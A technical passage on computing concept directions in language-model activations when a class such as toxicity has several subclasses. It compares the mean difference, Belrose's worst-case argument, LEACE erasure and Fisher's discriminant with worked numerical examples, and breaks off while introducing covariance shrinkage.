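# Estimating concept directions when the target class is multimodal

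## Concept directions, classes and subclasses

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space. Researchers use it to detect a concept, such as toxicity or truthfulness, or to change how strongly the model expresses it. They usually compute it by collecting text that shows the concept and text that does not, recording the model's activations for each, and subtracting one group's average from the other's. This method uses one average for all the text that shows the concept, even though toxic comments and false statements each come in several kinds, which a model may represent in quite different parts of the space.

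### Activations and contrast datasets

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then update each list in turn. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

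A contrast dataset contains a positive class of examples that show the concept and a negative class of examples that do not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built such datasets from multiple-choice questions. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran it through Llama 2-7B-Chat twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and recorded the activation at the answer letter after layer 13. For the concept "prefers immediate rewards", the impatient versions form the positive class. The two versions share the whole question, so little besides the answer can differ between them. In less closely matched datasets, the two classes often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out, and the direction may then encode one of those artifacts.

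Most of what follows can be drawn in two dimensions, with neutral comments as a cloud of activations centred on (0, 0) and insults as a cloud centred on (5, 0). The centre of each cloud is its class mean, the coordinate-by-coordinate average of its activations. The covariance matrix Σ describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances along each axis, and its off-diagonal entry measures whether the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. Both clouds are circular because they have variance 1 along each axis and covariance 0. A positive off-diagonal entry would stretch a cloud into an ellipse that tilts up to the right. The variance along any direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu, so Σ gives the spread in every direction.

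### One vector, two uses

The mean difference is δ = μ₊ − μ₋, the positive class mean minus the negative one. Other names for it include difference-in-means, DiM and mass-mean. In the picture it is (5, 0). *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a widely used way to estimate steering directions.

A probe uses the vector to detect the concept in the model's activations. It projects an activation x onto a direction w to get the score wᵀx, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose w = (1, 0), which is δ scaled to length 1, and the threshold is 2.5. The probe flags a text with activation (4, 1), which scores 4, but not one with activation (1, 3), which scores 1.

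Steering uses the vector to change the model's activations while it runs, replacing x with x + αδ, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a neutral activation at (0.5, 1) moves to (5.5, 1), inside the insult cloud. A negative α moves activations in the opposite direction, and is the natural choice for making a model less toxic. All the later layers compute on the altered activation, so its position is only a rough guide to what the model will write.

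Braun therefore measured how much steering changed the model's output, specifically its preference for one answer over the other. Steering moved that preference the wrong way on some questions. Across 36 datasets, behaviours whose two classes separated more cleanly along δ had larger steering effects and fewer of these reversals. This is a correlation, found in one fairly old model on multiple-choice answers, but it suggests that the geometry of the classes is worth checking before steering.

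A direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions on three models from different families, holding fixed how much each intervention disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. At the main layer studied, the best probe was never the best steering direction for either truthfulness or sentiment. Steering favoured directions closer to δ in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. How well a direction works as a probe is therefore weak evidence of how well it steers, and vice versa.

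### Measuring detection

A probe turns each class into a spread of scores along a line. The simplest measure of how far apart the two spreads lie is d′, their separation in standard deviations. It is the distance between the two average scores divided by the square root of the average of the two variances. In the picture so far, d′ is 5.

The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that score above the threshold. It matters most where negatives are common. On a forum with a million harmless comments a day, a rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong flags a day. Raising the threshold lowers the rate, but the probe misses more positives.

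AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC can still come with a low detection rate when few false positives are allowed. If positive and negative scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, a separation of 2 standard deviations between their means gives an AUC of 0.92, but a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate detects only 37% of the positives. At a separation of 3, the AUC is 0.98 and the same false-positive rate allows 75% to be detected.

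### When a class has several groups

Toxicity is a broad label. Perspective API, a service that scores comments for moderators, applies it to comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). It also scores insults, threats and attacks on identity groups separately. An insult to someone's intelligence and a threat to hurt them share little vocabulary, and a model may well put them in different regions of its representation space. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports several distinct toxic directions in GPT-2.

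The standard way to write down such a class is as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds:

p(x) = p₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + p_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each cloud is a subclass. Subclass k has a mean μ_k, a covariance Σ_k and a weight p_k, which is its share of the class. The weights add up to 1. The class is multimodal if its subclasses form separate groups. A class can fit the formula without being multimodal, because two clouds that overlap heavily merge into a single hump. In one dimension, two subclasses with equal weights and equal standard deviations produce two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

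In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) model both classes of a contrast dataset in this way. They argue that steering with one mean difference implicitly assumes that the concept is homogeneous. This assumption is common. *MAxBench* (2026) notes that most steering methods give each concept a single direction.

The example can be extended by giving the toxic class three subclasses. Neutral comments stay at (0, 0). Insults make up 60% of the toxic class and stay at (5, 0). Identity attacks make up 20% and centre on (5, −4), and threats make up the other 20% and centre on (0, 4). Every cloud is round with standard deviation 1. The toxic class mean is the weighted average of the three centres, 0.6·(5, 0) + 0.2·(5, −4) + 0.2·(0, 4) = (4, 0). Since the neutral mean is at the origin, δ is also (4, 0). A subclass offset is a subclass mean minus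 the mean of the negative class, and δ is always the weighted average of these offsets.

Whoever assembles the dataset determines the weights, which can be very uneven. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) describes 159,571 Wikipedia comments, of which 4.21% are labeled as insults and 0.10% as threats. With about 42 insults for every threat, threats have very little effect on an average over such a sample.

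The average of several groups may not resemble any of them. *MAST* (2026) measured this in a model that takes both images and text. On each of four visual tasks, the model's activations formed separate clusters, and the overall mean fell in the empty region between them. The average similarity between that mean and the clusters ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 across the tasks, where 1 means the same direction.

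### What multimodality is confused with

Human categories are not necessarily subclasses in a model, though they are the easiest thing to mistake for them. People distinguish insults from obscenities, for example, but a model may not. The labels also overlap. In the data behind *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022), 95% of the obscene comments are also insults, as are 25 of the 28 threats. Labels can also diverge from their definitions. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reports that the scheme annotators followed for Perspective differs from the public definition of toxicity.

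Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, tested more directly whether concepts occupy regions of their own. They fitted a cone-shaped region to each concept's activations, then measured what share of the examples inside it were positive, using equal numbers of fresh positive and negative examples. For 43 human-labelled word categories in a small language model, the share averaged 0.566, where 0.5 means no separation. For groups built from particular words in context, it was 0.786. The cone has to stretch to its most distant example, so 0.566 probably understates how well the model separates the categories. Still, the result is weak support for assuming that a named category is a subclass. One label can also cover two groups, as in an image model where Tang and colleagues found that pictures labelled "stripes" formed two clusters.

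A continuous curve can also be mistaken for a set of groups. While a model writes fixed-width text, it tracks the number of characters in the line so far, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) cites this count as an example of activations that lie along a curved one-dimensional path. A clustering algorithm can divide the path into five or eight pieces, but none of the boundaries corresponds to anything in the model.

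*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the days of the week behave more like seven separate states in Llama-3.1-8B than like such a curve, even though their activations sit in calendar order around a ring. Moving an early-layer activation steadily around the ring changed the model's behaviour little near each day and quickly in between. The points between days also didn't seem to represent anything. For example, moving halfway from one day to the next, which could have meant a later hour, shifted the model's predicted time of day by less than 0.02 hours.

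Natural text at first seemed to contradict this, because activations for the same weekday were scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters appeared. So a scatter plot without visible groups does not rule out subclasses. The result may not carry over to concepts that vary by degrees. For colour and temperature, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly as activations move between known points.

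A single elongated group is the hardest case to distinguish from several separate groups, because both can have the same mean and covariance. The toxic class in the picture has a mean of (4, 0), variances of 5 and 7.4, and an off-diagonal entry of −4. A single tilted ellipse with a standard deviation of 3.2 along its length and 1.4 across has the same mean and covariance, so any direction computed from class means and covariances alone is the same for both. Clustering doesn't settle the matter either. The k-means algorithm, which Abdullaev and colleagues use, assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, so it returns k clusters whether the data form one ellipse or three separate groups. The two cases differ in the empty space between the separate groups. This difference matters because one direction that accounts for the shape of the cloud may work well for an elongated group, while separate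 groups may need several.

### Two questions for a single direction

When a class is multimodal, one direction may not detect every subclass or move every subclass the right way. The table shows whether δ does so for each subclass of the toxic class in the picture. The probe's threshold allows 1% false positives, and steering subtracts δ once to make the text less toxic. Distances are measured from each subclass mean to the neutral mean, in standard deviations.

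| Subclass | AUC against neutral | Share detected | Distance before steering | Distance after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | above 0.999 | 99.6% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Identity attacks | above 0.999 | 99.6% | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Threats | 0.50 | 1% | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Over the whole toxic class, the probe has an AUC of 0.90 and catches 80% of the examples. It cannot distinguish threats from neutral examples, because their offset is perpendicular to δ, but someone who saw only those two figures might well deploy it. Steering by subtracting δ moves threats further from neutral. The probe catches nearly all identity attacks, but steering leaves them about as far from neutral as threats were before steering.

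## What the mean difference estimates and what it guarantees

### A weighted average of offsets

With subclass means μ_k and weights p_k, the positive class has mean Σ p_k μ_k. The weights add up to 1, so subtracting the negative mean from this total is the same as subtracting it from every term:

δ = Σ p_k μ_k − μ₋ = Σ p_k (μ_k − μ₋) = Σ p_k δ_k

Here δ_k is the offset of subclass k. The mean difference thus estimates an average offset, and how closely it resembles the offset of subclass j depends on all the others:

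δ·δ_j = p_j |δ_j|² + Σ_{k≠j} p_k δ_k·δ_j

The first term is always positive. The second is negative when the other offsets point away from δ_j on balance, and it can easily outweigh the first if subclass j is rare.

In the simplest case, K subclasses have equal weights and their offsets are orthogonal, each of length r. The cross terms vanish, so δ·δ_j = r²/K. The squared length of δ is K · (1/K²) · r² = r²/K, so δ has length r/√K. The cosine between δ and each offset is therefore

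(r²/K) / (r · r/√K) = 1/√K

With equal weights, the cosine between δ and each subclass direction is 0.71 for two subclasses, 0.5 for four (an angle of 60 degrees), and 0.25 for sixteen. With unequal weights, the cosine for subclass j is p_j / √(Σ p_k²). If one of four subclasses makes up 70% of the class and the others 10% each, the cosine is 0.97 for the common subclass and 0.14 for each rare one.

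A cosine of 0.5 between δ and each subclass's offset weakens both probing and steering. Suppose four equal subclasses have orthogonal offsets of length 6, and every cloud is round with standard deviation 1. A probe along δ places each subclass 3 standard deviations above the negatives and detects 75% of it at a 1% false-positive rate. That probe is still usable, though one along the subclass's own offset would detect nearly all of it. Steering works less well, because adding δ to the negative mean only reduces its distance from each subclass mean from 6 to 5.2, and no other multiple of δ brings it closer.

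### The smallest average error

There is still a precise sense in which δ is the best single displacement. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider matched pairs of a positive and a negative activation, and look for the one vector v that brings the negatives closest to their positive partners in mean squared distance. Write d for the difference within a pair. Its average is δ, so the error splits into two parts:

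E|d − v|² = E|d − δ|² + |δ − v|²

Only the second part depends on v, and it is zero at v = δ. The first part is the spread of the individual differences, which no constant vector can remove. In the four-subclass case, if the negatives paired with each subclass share one mean, δ reduces the squared distance between the centres from 36 to 27. Im and Li note that the result doesn't guarantee the best outcome for every individual example.

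They also steered a Llama 7B chat model with δ, the weights of a trained classifier, and two vectors from principal component analysis, which finds directions of greatest variance. The steered model answered multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and δ gave the highest accuracy for all seven. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, accuracy was 90% with δ, 82% with the classifier weights and at most 68% with the principal component vectors.

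*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports clusters in corrigibility. It used a nonlinear method to compute a separate steering displacement for each activation, then compared each displacement with δ. The distribution of cosines had several peaks. Together, the two results suggest that δ can steer tolerably well as a compromise between clusters, at least on multiple-choice questions. Steering is more likely to fail when δ points the wrong way for one of the clusters.

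### Belrose's worst-case argument

Squared error measures distance in activation space, but steering depends on the direction the model uses for the concept, which researchers usually don't know. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Nora Belrose proved that δ is the safest direction to steer along when the model's direction is unknown.

The argument concerns additive edits, which steer by adding au, where u is a unit vector and a > 0. It assumes that the model's internal score for the concept is linear, η(x) = βᵀx + b, so the edit changes the score by aβᵀu. The best u would point along β, but β is unknown, so the aim is to choose a u that works well even for the least favourable plausible β.

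A linear predictor is plausible if it is an **admissible predictor**, meaning that its expected loss is strictly lower than the trivially attainable loss, which is the lowest expected loss that any constant score can achieve. This is a weak condition, since a constant score ignores the activation. The loss function L(η, z) penalises the score η on an example with label z, where the label Z is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The loss must be convex in η and monotonic, which means that raising the score never increases the loss on a positive example and never reduces it on a negative one. The logistic loss, which most probes minimise in training, meets both conditions.

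**Theorem 1.** Every admissible predictor has βᵀδ > 0.

To prove it, suppose that βᵀδ ≤ 0. This quantity is the average score of the positives, m₁, minus the average score of the negatives, m₀. So m₁ ≤ m₀, and the overall average m lies between them. Now change the scores in two steps:

1. Give every example the average score of its class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so this step cannot increase the expected loss.
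2. Move both classes to the overall average m. The positives' score rises or stays put, and the negatives' score falls or stays put, so monotonicity means that this step cannot increase the loss either.

Every example now has the same score, and a constant score cannot beat the trivially attainable loss. The original predictor therefore couldn't beat it either, so it was not admissible.

**Theorem 2.** If βᵀδ > 0, there is a scale c > 0 and a shift b for which cβᵀx + b is admissible.

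With the logistic loss, for example, we can start from the best constant score and increase c from zero. The expected loss initially changes at the rate −π(1−π)βᵀδ, where π is the share of positives in the data. This rate is negative, so a small enough positive c gives a lower expected loss than the constant score.

**Theorem 3.** Among all directions u of length 1, δ/|δ| maximises the worst-case effect βᵀu over the admissible predictors.

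Theorem 1 implies that a push along δ raises every admissible score. δ is the only direction with this property. For any other direction u, some β has a positive inner product with δ and a negative one with u. By Theorem 2, that β is admissible at some scale, so a push along u lowers at least one admissible score.

### A guarantee of sign, not size

"Worst-case optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Any admissible predictor η can be mixed with the best constant score b* to get tη + (1−t)b*, with t between 0 and 1. Because the loss is convex, the mixture's loss is at most the weighted average of the two losses, which is below the trivially attainable loss for any t above zero. The mixture is therefore admissible, but adding δ changes its score only t times as much as it changes η's. This effect shrinks to zero as t does, so the worst-case effect along δ is zero in the limit. δ is still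 optimal because every other direction has a negative worst case.

Fixing the length of β would not guarantee an effect of any particular size, because Theorem 2 also allows directions almost perpendicular to δ. A stronger assumption about the predictor's loss would guarantee one. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best constant predictor has a logistic loss of 0.69. If a predictor has a loss of 0.50, the same use of Jensen's inequality shows that its average scores for the two classes differ by at least 0.87. Adding δ once raises any linear score by exactly the difference between its two class averages. A gain of 0.87 in log-odds would move a prediction from 50% to 70%. This is a real effect, but it depends on the assumption that the model's own score separates the labelled classes fairly well.

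### What changes when the class is multimodal

These proofs use only the class means and do not assume that a class has a single mode, so the theorems hold for a class with any number of subclasses. They are restricted to "admissible" predictors, a term that refers to predictors of the pooled label.

Suppose that 80% of the positives lie around (4, 0), 20% lie around (−2, 3), and the negatives lie around the origin. Then

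δ = 0.8·(4, 0) + 0.2·(−2, 3) = (2.8, 0.6)

The mean difference δ = (2.8, 0.6) has an inner product of 11.2 with the common subclass's offset and 2.8·(−2) + 0.6·3 = −3.8 with the rare subclass's offset, (−2, 3). If the model has a linear score whose weight vector β equals the rare subclass's offset, adding δ lowers that score by 3.8.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. On the score β = (−2, 3), the common subclass averages −8 and the rare one 13, so the positives average 0.8·(−8) + 0.2·13 = −3.8, against 0 for the negatives. No positive rescaling or shift makes this score predict the pooled label better than a constant, so it is not admissible and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Yet someone worried about the rare subclass would care about this score, because it separates that subclass from the negatives with an AUC of 0.995 if all the clouds are round with standard deviation 1.

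A probe along δ fails here too. Its AUC is 0.997 for the common subclass but 0.17 for the rare one, whose examples mostly score below the negatives.

Not every single direction fails as δ does. The direction (1, 2) has an inner product of 4 with both offsets, and a probe along it has an AUC of 0.90 for each subclass. As a steering direction, however, it has the weakness that Theorem 3 identifies. If the model's score were β = (3, −2), which is admissible at some scale because its inner product with δ is 7.2, adding (1, 2) would lower the score. The choice between δ and (1, 2) therefore depends on whether we want to guard against a model with a single score for the pooled concept or one with a separate score for each subclass.

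The mean difference δ also depends on the mix of subclasses in the dataset. If the rare subclass makes up a share q of the positives, its offset has an inner product of 21q − 8 with δ, which is positive once q exceeds 38%. The common subclass's offset has a positive inner product with δ until q reaches 67%. At equal shares, δ is (1, 1.5) and has a positive inner product with both offsets. Belrose's theorems hold at every value of q, but the set of admissible predictors changes with q, so "worst case" means the worst case for the mix of examples in the collected dataset.

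Experiments also cast some doubt on the assumption of one linear score. Adding δ would change such a score by the same amount on every input. Braun measured reversals on some questions, which a linear score could explain only with some further nonlinearity in how the score affects the answer. Braun also found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Subclasses with different offsets would make these directions less similar, but so would noise.

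In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model the difference between two activations as a sum of overlapping contributions from many concepts. Different combinations of concepts can produce the same observed difference, and the remaining sideways part of a steering vector may help the target concept under one combination and suppress it under another. On this account, difference vectors reveal roughly how strong the sideways effect is but not whether it helps on a given input. This is compatible with Belrose's proof, which concerns a fixed linear score rather than the output on a particular input. It does mean that guaranteeing the sign of the score does not guarantee the effect on any given response.

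### Noisy labels and unknown concepts

In Belrose's defense, sign safety is what a researcher needs when the labels are unreliable. Belrose gives the example of truth, where human annotators share some misconceptions and a model may track a different concept, Z′, that only correlates with truth. Nobody can then say how large the effect on Z′ should be. But if the model's best linear predictor of Z′ also beats a constant at predicting the labels Z, adding δ will at least move that predictor's output in the right direction. This seems a good reason to prefer δ over a direction fitted closely to doubtful labels.

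Random labelling errors do even less harm than the worst case. If errors don't depend on the activation within each true class, each labelled class is a mixture of the two true classes, and the difference between the labelled classes' means points in the same direction as δ but is shorter. With balanced classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, it is 80% as long as δ.

Label errors that fall on one subclass can make the direction worse for that subclass. Suppose the example has as many negatives as positives, and annotators mistake half of the rare subclass for negatives. The rare subclass's share of the labelled positives falls to 11%, and the mislabelled examples pull the negative mean towards (−2, 3). The new mean difference is about (3.52, 0.06), and its inner product with the rare offset falls from −3.8 to −6.8. The theorems still apply to the labels as given, but the direction is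 worse for the examples that the annotators overlooked. Sign safety is therefore a poor argument when the label may cover several latent concepts, though it is a good one when the doubt is about a single concept.

### Erasing δ

Concept erasure aims to make a concept undetectable rather than strengthen or weaken it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) calls a concept linearly guarded when no linear predictor can predict it better than a constant does, under any convex loss. The paper proves that this happens exactly when all the class means are equal.

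For a binary concept, the proof is close to the one above. If the means are equal, Jensen's inequality shows that no linear predictor does better than a constant one. If they differ, β = δ has a positive inner product with δ, so it is admissible by Theorem 2. A second post from EleutherAI states the same condition in terms of covariance. Since Cov(X, Z) = π(1−π)δ, the activations are uncorrelated with the label exactly when δ is zero. A transformation x → Px + b therefore removes the linearly available information if and only if Pδ = 0.

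Many transformations satisfy Pδ = 0, including one that maps every activation to zero. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a binary concept and an invertible covariance matrix, it is

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations together. The edit moves x along δ, but reads off how far to move it along Σ⁻¹δ, which is parallel to the Fisher direction. The more familiar recipe measures and removes the component along δ itself. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, show that this recipe is a special case of LEACE for standardised activations, which have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Elsewhere it still equalises the means, but it may disturb the activations more than necessary.

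The *LEACE* experiments suggest that the disturbance can be small. Erasing gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, left logistic regression no better than chance at predicting gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

With a multimodal class, however, a concept can be linearly guarded while a linear probe can still detect one of its subclasses. In the example, any eraser that removes only δ keeps the coordinate perpendicular to it. On that coordinate, the common subclass averages −0.84 and the rare one 3.35. The negatives average 0, and so does the weighted average of the positives, as the theorem requires. At a 1% false-positive rate, a probe built for the common subclass detects 95% of it before the erasure and 7% afterwards. For the rare subclass, the best probe's detection rate falls only from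 90% to 85%.

Even the pooled label can still be partly recovered, since ranking examples by the remaining coordinate, with its sign reversed, gives an AUC of 0.58. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal means rule out a lower convex loss but not a useful ranking. They also note that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser but can fail on new data because of sampling error.

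Steering the whole positive class back by δ leaves the same structure behind. Like the threats in the toxicity example, the rare subclass ends up further from the negative mean, at 5.4 instead of 3.6. In *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, Singh (2025) proves that this translation is the smallest affine change, in the least-squares sense, to one class that gives it the other's mean. Matching the covariances too leads to optimal transport. Singh also warns against treating erasure as a way to make a model less toxic, because a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text.

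He et al. found a version of the subgroup problem in image models. They erased one attribute with LEACE and then tried to predict it among images that shared a second attribute. Each group in their experiments contained images from both classes, unlike the subclasses here, but the averaging is similar. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the erased attribute remained detectable within groups in all four models tested. They also erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays. An attacker who ignored the diagnosis then did worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone. This made the erasure look successful, but the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

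## Fisher's discriminant and correlated variation

The mean difference δ ignores how activations vary within each class. Coordinates often vary together, and a probe can use these correlations to cancel some of the noise in its scores. Ronald Fisher worked out the best way to do this in 1936, while looking for the combination of flower measurements that best separated species of iris.

### The direction that separates two classes best

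Let S be the within-class covariance, taken here as the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Along a direction w, the average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀδ, and scores vary around their own class average with variance wᵀSw. Fisher's method chooses w to make the squared difference as large as possible relative to the variance:

J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀSw)

This ratio is the square of the separation d′. To find its maximum, substitute v = S^{1/2}w, which turns it into (vᵀS^{−1/2}δ)² / |v|². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most δᵀS⁻¹δ, and it reaches that value only when v is parallel to S^{−1/2}δ. Converting back to w gives the Fisher direction:

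w = S⁻¹δ

Multiplying activations by S^{−1/2} rescales the space so that the within-class variation is equal in every direction. A probe along the Fisher direction gives the same scores as a probe along the mean difference in that rescaled space.

Suppose that insults and neutral comments differ on average by δ = (2, 0). Comments in both classes also vary in emotional intensity, which moves activations along (1, 1), and there is a little isotropic noise. Let the variance along each axis be 1 and the covariance 0.8. The Fisher direction is then proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own, but it varies with intensity. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first therefore removes most of the variation due to intensity. The separation rises from 2.0 standard deviations along δ to 3.3 along the Fisher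 direction, and the share of insults detected at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 37% to 84%.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance S, no other rule does better, linear or not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the highest detection rate at any given false-positive rate comes from thresholding the ratio of the two class densities. The logarithm of that ratio is

log p₊(x)/p₋(x) = δᵀS⁻¹x − ½ δᵀS⁻¹(μ₊ + μ₋)

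The terms quadratic in x cancel because the classes share S, leaving the Fisher score minus a constant. S⁻¹δ depends only on means and covariances, so we can compute it for classes of any shape, but the optimality proof does not apply if a class consists of separate subclasses.

Two classes yield only one Fisher direction, however many subclasses they contain. If the scores along a second direction w₂ are uncorrelated with those along the first within the classes, then w₂ᵀSw = 0. Since Sw = δ, we have w₂ᵀδ = 0, so the two class averages coincide along w₂ and Fisher's ratio is zero. In the toxicity example with three subclasses, the only Fisher direction is proportional to (2.1, 1), which does give threats a higher average score than neutral comments. To get more directions, we would have to treat the subclasses as separate classes.

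### The angle between the Fisher direction and δ

The two directions coincide exactly when δ is an eigenvector of S. If S⁻¹δ = cδ, multiplying both sides by S gives Sδ = δ/c, and the same steps work in reverse. Every δ meets this condition when the within-class variation is equal in every direction. Otherwise δ must lie along one of the principal axes of that variation.

When δ is not an eigenvector, the condition number κ of S limits how far apart the directions can be. This is the largest eigenvalue M divided by the smallest, m, or in other words the variance along the cloud's longest axis divided by the variance along its shortest. Let u be S^{−1/2}δ scaled to length 1. The cosine between δ and S⁻¹δ is then

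cos θ = 1 / √(uᵀSu · uᵀS⁻¹u)

Every eigenvalue s lies between m and M, so (s − m)(M − s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s + mM/s ≤ m + M. Averaging this over the eigenvalues, with the squared components of u as weights, gives

uᵀSu + mM · uᵀS⁻¹u ≤ m + M

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so 2√(mM · uᵀSu · uᵀS⁻¹u) ≤ m + M. Rearranging gives a form of Kantorovich's inequality:

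cos θ ≥ 2√(mM) / (m + M) = 2√κ / (1 + κ)

At κ = 100 the bound is 0.20, which allows an angle of 79 degrees. At κ = 10,000 it is 0.02.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* proves a looser bound of 1/κ, or 0.01 at κ = 100. Its proof bounds the numerator and denominator of the cosine formula separately. The numerator is smallest when δ lies along the longest axis of the cloud, and the denominator is largest when δ lies along the shortest, but δ can't do both unless κ = 1. The paper uses its bound to argue that the two directions are strongly aligned when κ is moderate. Even the tighter bound supports this only when κ is quite small, since it falls to 0.6 at κ = 9.

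The cosine between δ and the Fisher direction is also a poor measure of how much separation is lost by using δ. The ratio of the separation along δ to that along the Fisher direction is |δ|² / √(δᵀSδ · δᵀS⁻¹δ). This ratio has the same lower bound as the cosine, but reaches it for different values of δ. For example, if the variances along the two axes are 100 and 1, the cosine is 0.20 and the ratio is 71% for δ = (10, 1), while the cosine is 0.71 and the ratio is 20% for δ = (1, 1).

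### Filters and patterns

In the example with emotional intensity, the weight of −0.8 on the second coordinate helps a probe detect insults, but it doesn't mean that insults have lower values there. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) distinguish between filters, which extract a signal from data, and patterns, which describe how the signal appears in the data. They note that the right choice depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, whereas a device for communicating with a paralysed patient must extract the patient's mental state as accurately as possible.

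A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and a second equals the noise. Adding them recovers the quantity exactly, so the filter gives both the same weight, although the second is unrelated to the quantity.

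To turn a filter w into its pattern, Haufe and colleagues' method takes the covariance of each input with the filter's output. This is Σw, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations together. With equally large classes, Σ = S + δδᵀ/4, so the pattern that belongs to the Fisher direction is

ΣS⁻¹δ = (1 + δᵀS⁻¹δ/4) δ

This is parallel to δ. The Fisher direction is therefore a filter for the concept, and the mean difference is the corresponding pattern, so the two estimate different vectors.

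This suggests detecting with S⁻¹δ and steering with δ. In the example, suppose we move an activation from the neutral mean along the Fisher direction until its Fisher probe score matches that of an average insult. It ends up at (1.22, −0.98), 1.25 away from the insult mean. Its second coordinate has fallen by almost one standard deviation, although insults and neutral comments don't differ in that coordinate. Later layers might respond to that change as well. If the model's own score had weights β = (1, 2), this push would lower it by 0.7, whereas adding δ would raise it by 2. Belrose's Theorem 3 guarantees that, for any direction other than δ, some β gives a score that falls under the push but rises when δ is added.

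There is also a reasonable argument for steering along the Fisher direction. The later layers have to read the concept from noisy activations too, and training may have led them to cancel the noise as a Fisher probe does. If β were parallel to (1, −0.8), a push of fixed length would have the largest effect along the Fisher direction, and a push along δ would have 78% of that effect. So the case for steering with δ depends partly on not knowing what the later layers read.

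### Why S is hard to invert

So far we have assumed that we know S. For Llama 2-7B-Chat, S is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 8.4 million distinct entries. A dataset with 128 examples of each class gives only 254 independent deviations from the class means. The estimated S therefore has zero variance along the other 3,842 directions and cannot be inverted.

Having more examples than dimensions removes the zero eigenvalues, but the estimate of S can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true S is the identity matrix and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The eigenvalues of the estimate should all be 1, but they range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance is most underestimated. With N examples and d dimensions, the resulting direction has a cosine of about √(1 − d/N) with the true Fisher direction, even if we know δ exactly.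 The cosine is 0.71 for 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and 0.30 if there are only 10% more examples than dimensions.

Cosmologists face a related problem when they estimate covariances from a limited number of simulated volumes. *Improved Cosmological Constraints from Morphology-Based Marked Correlation Functions* (2026) multiplies the inverse covariance by (N − d − 2)/(N − 1) to correct its bias, and uses coarse bins to keep d small. The correction requires N > d + 2 and would not improve a concept direction, because rescaling the inverse does not change the direction of S⁻¹δ.

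Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina showed in 2004 that Fisher's rule, computed with a generalised inverse, becomes no better than a coin toss if the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples. A cruder rule that keeps each coordinate's variance but sets every covariance to zero can still work well, even when the coordinates are correlated, as long as the class means can be estimated accurately enough. In the worst case it retains a share 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the ideal separation, where κ is now the condition number of the correlation matrix.

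Shrinkage is a compromise between the two. It replaces S with

S_λ = (1 − λ)S + λs̄I

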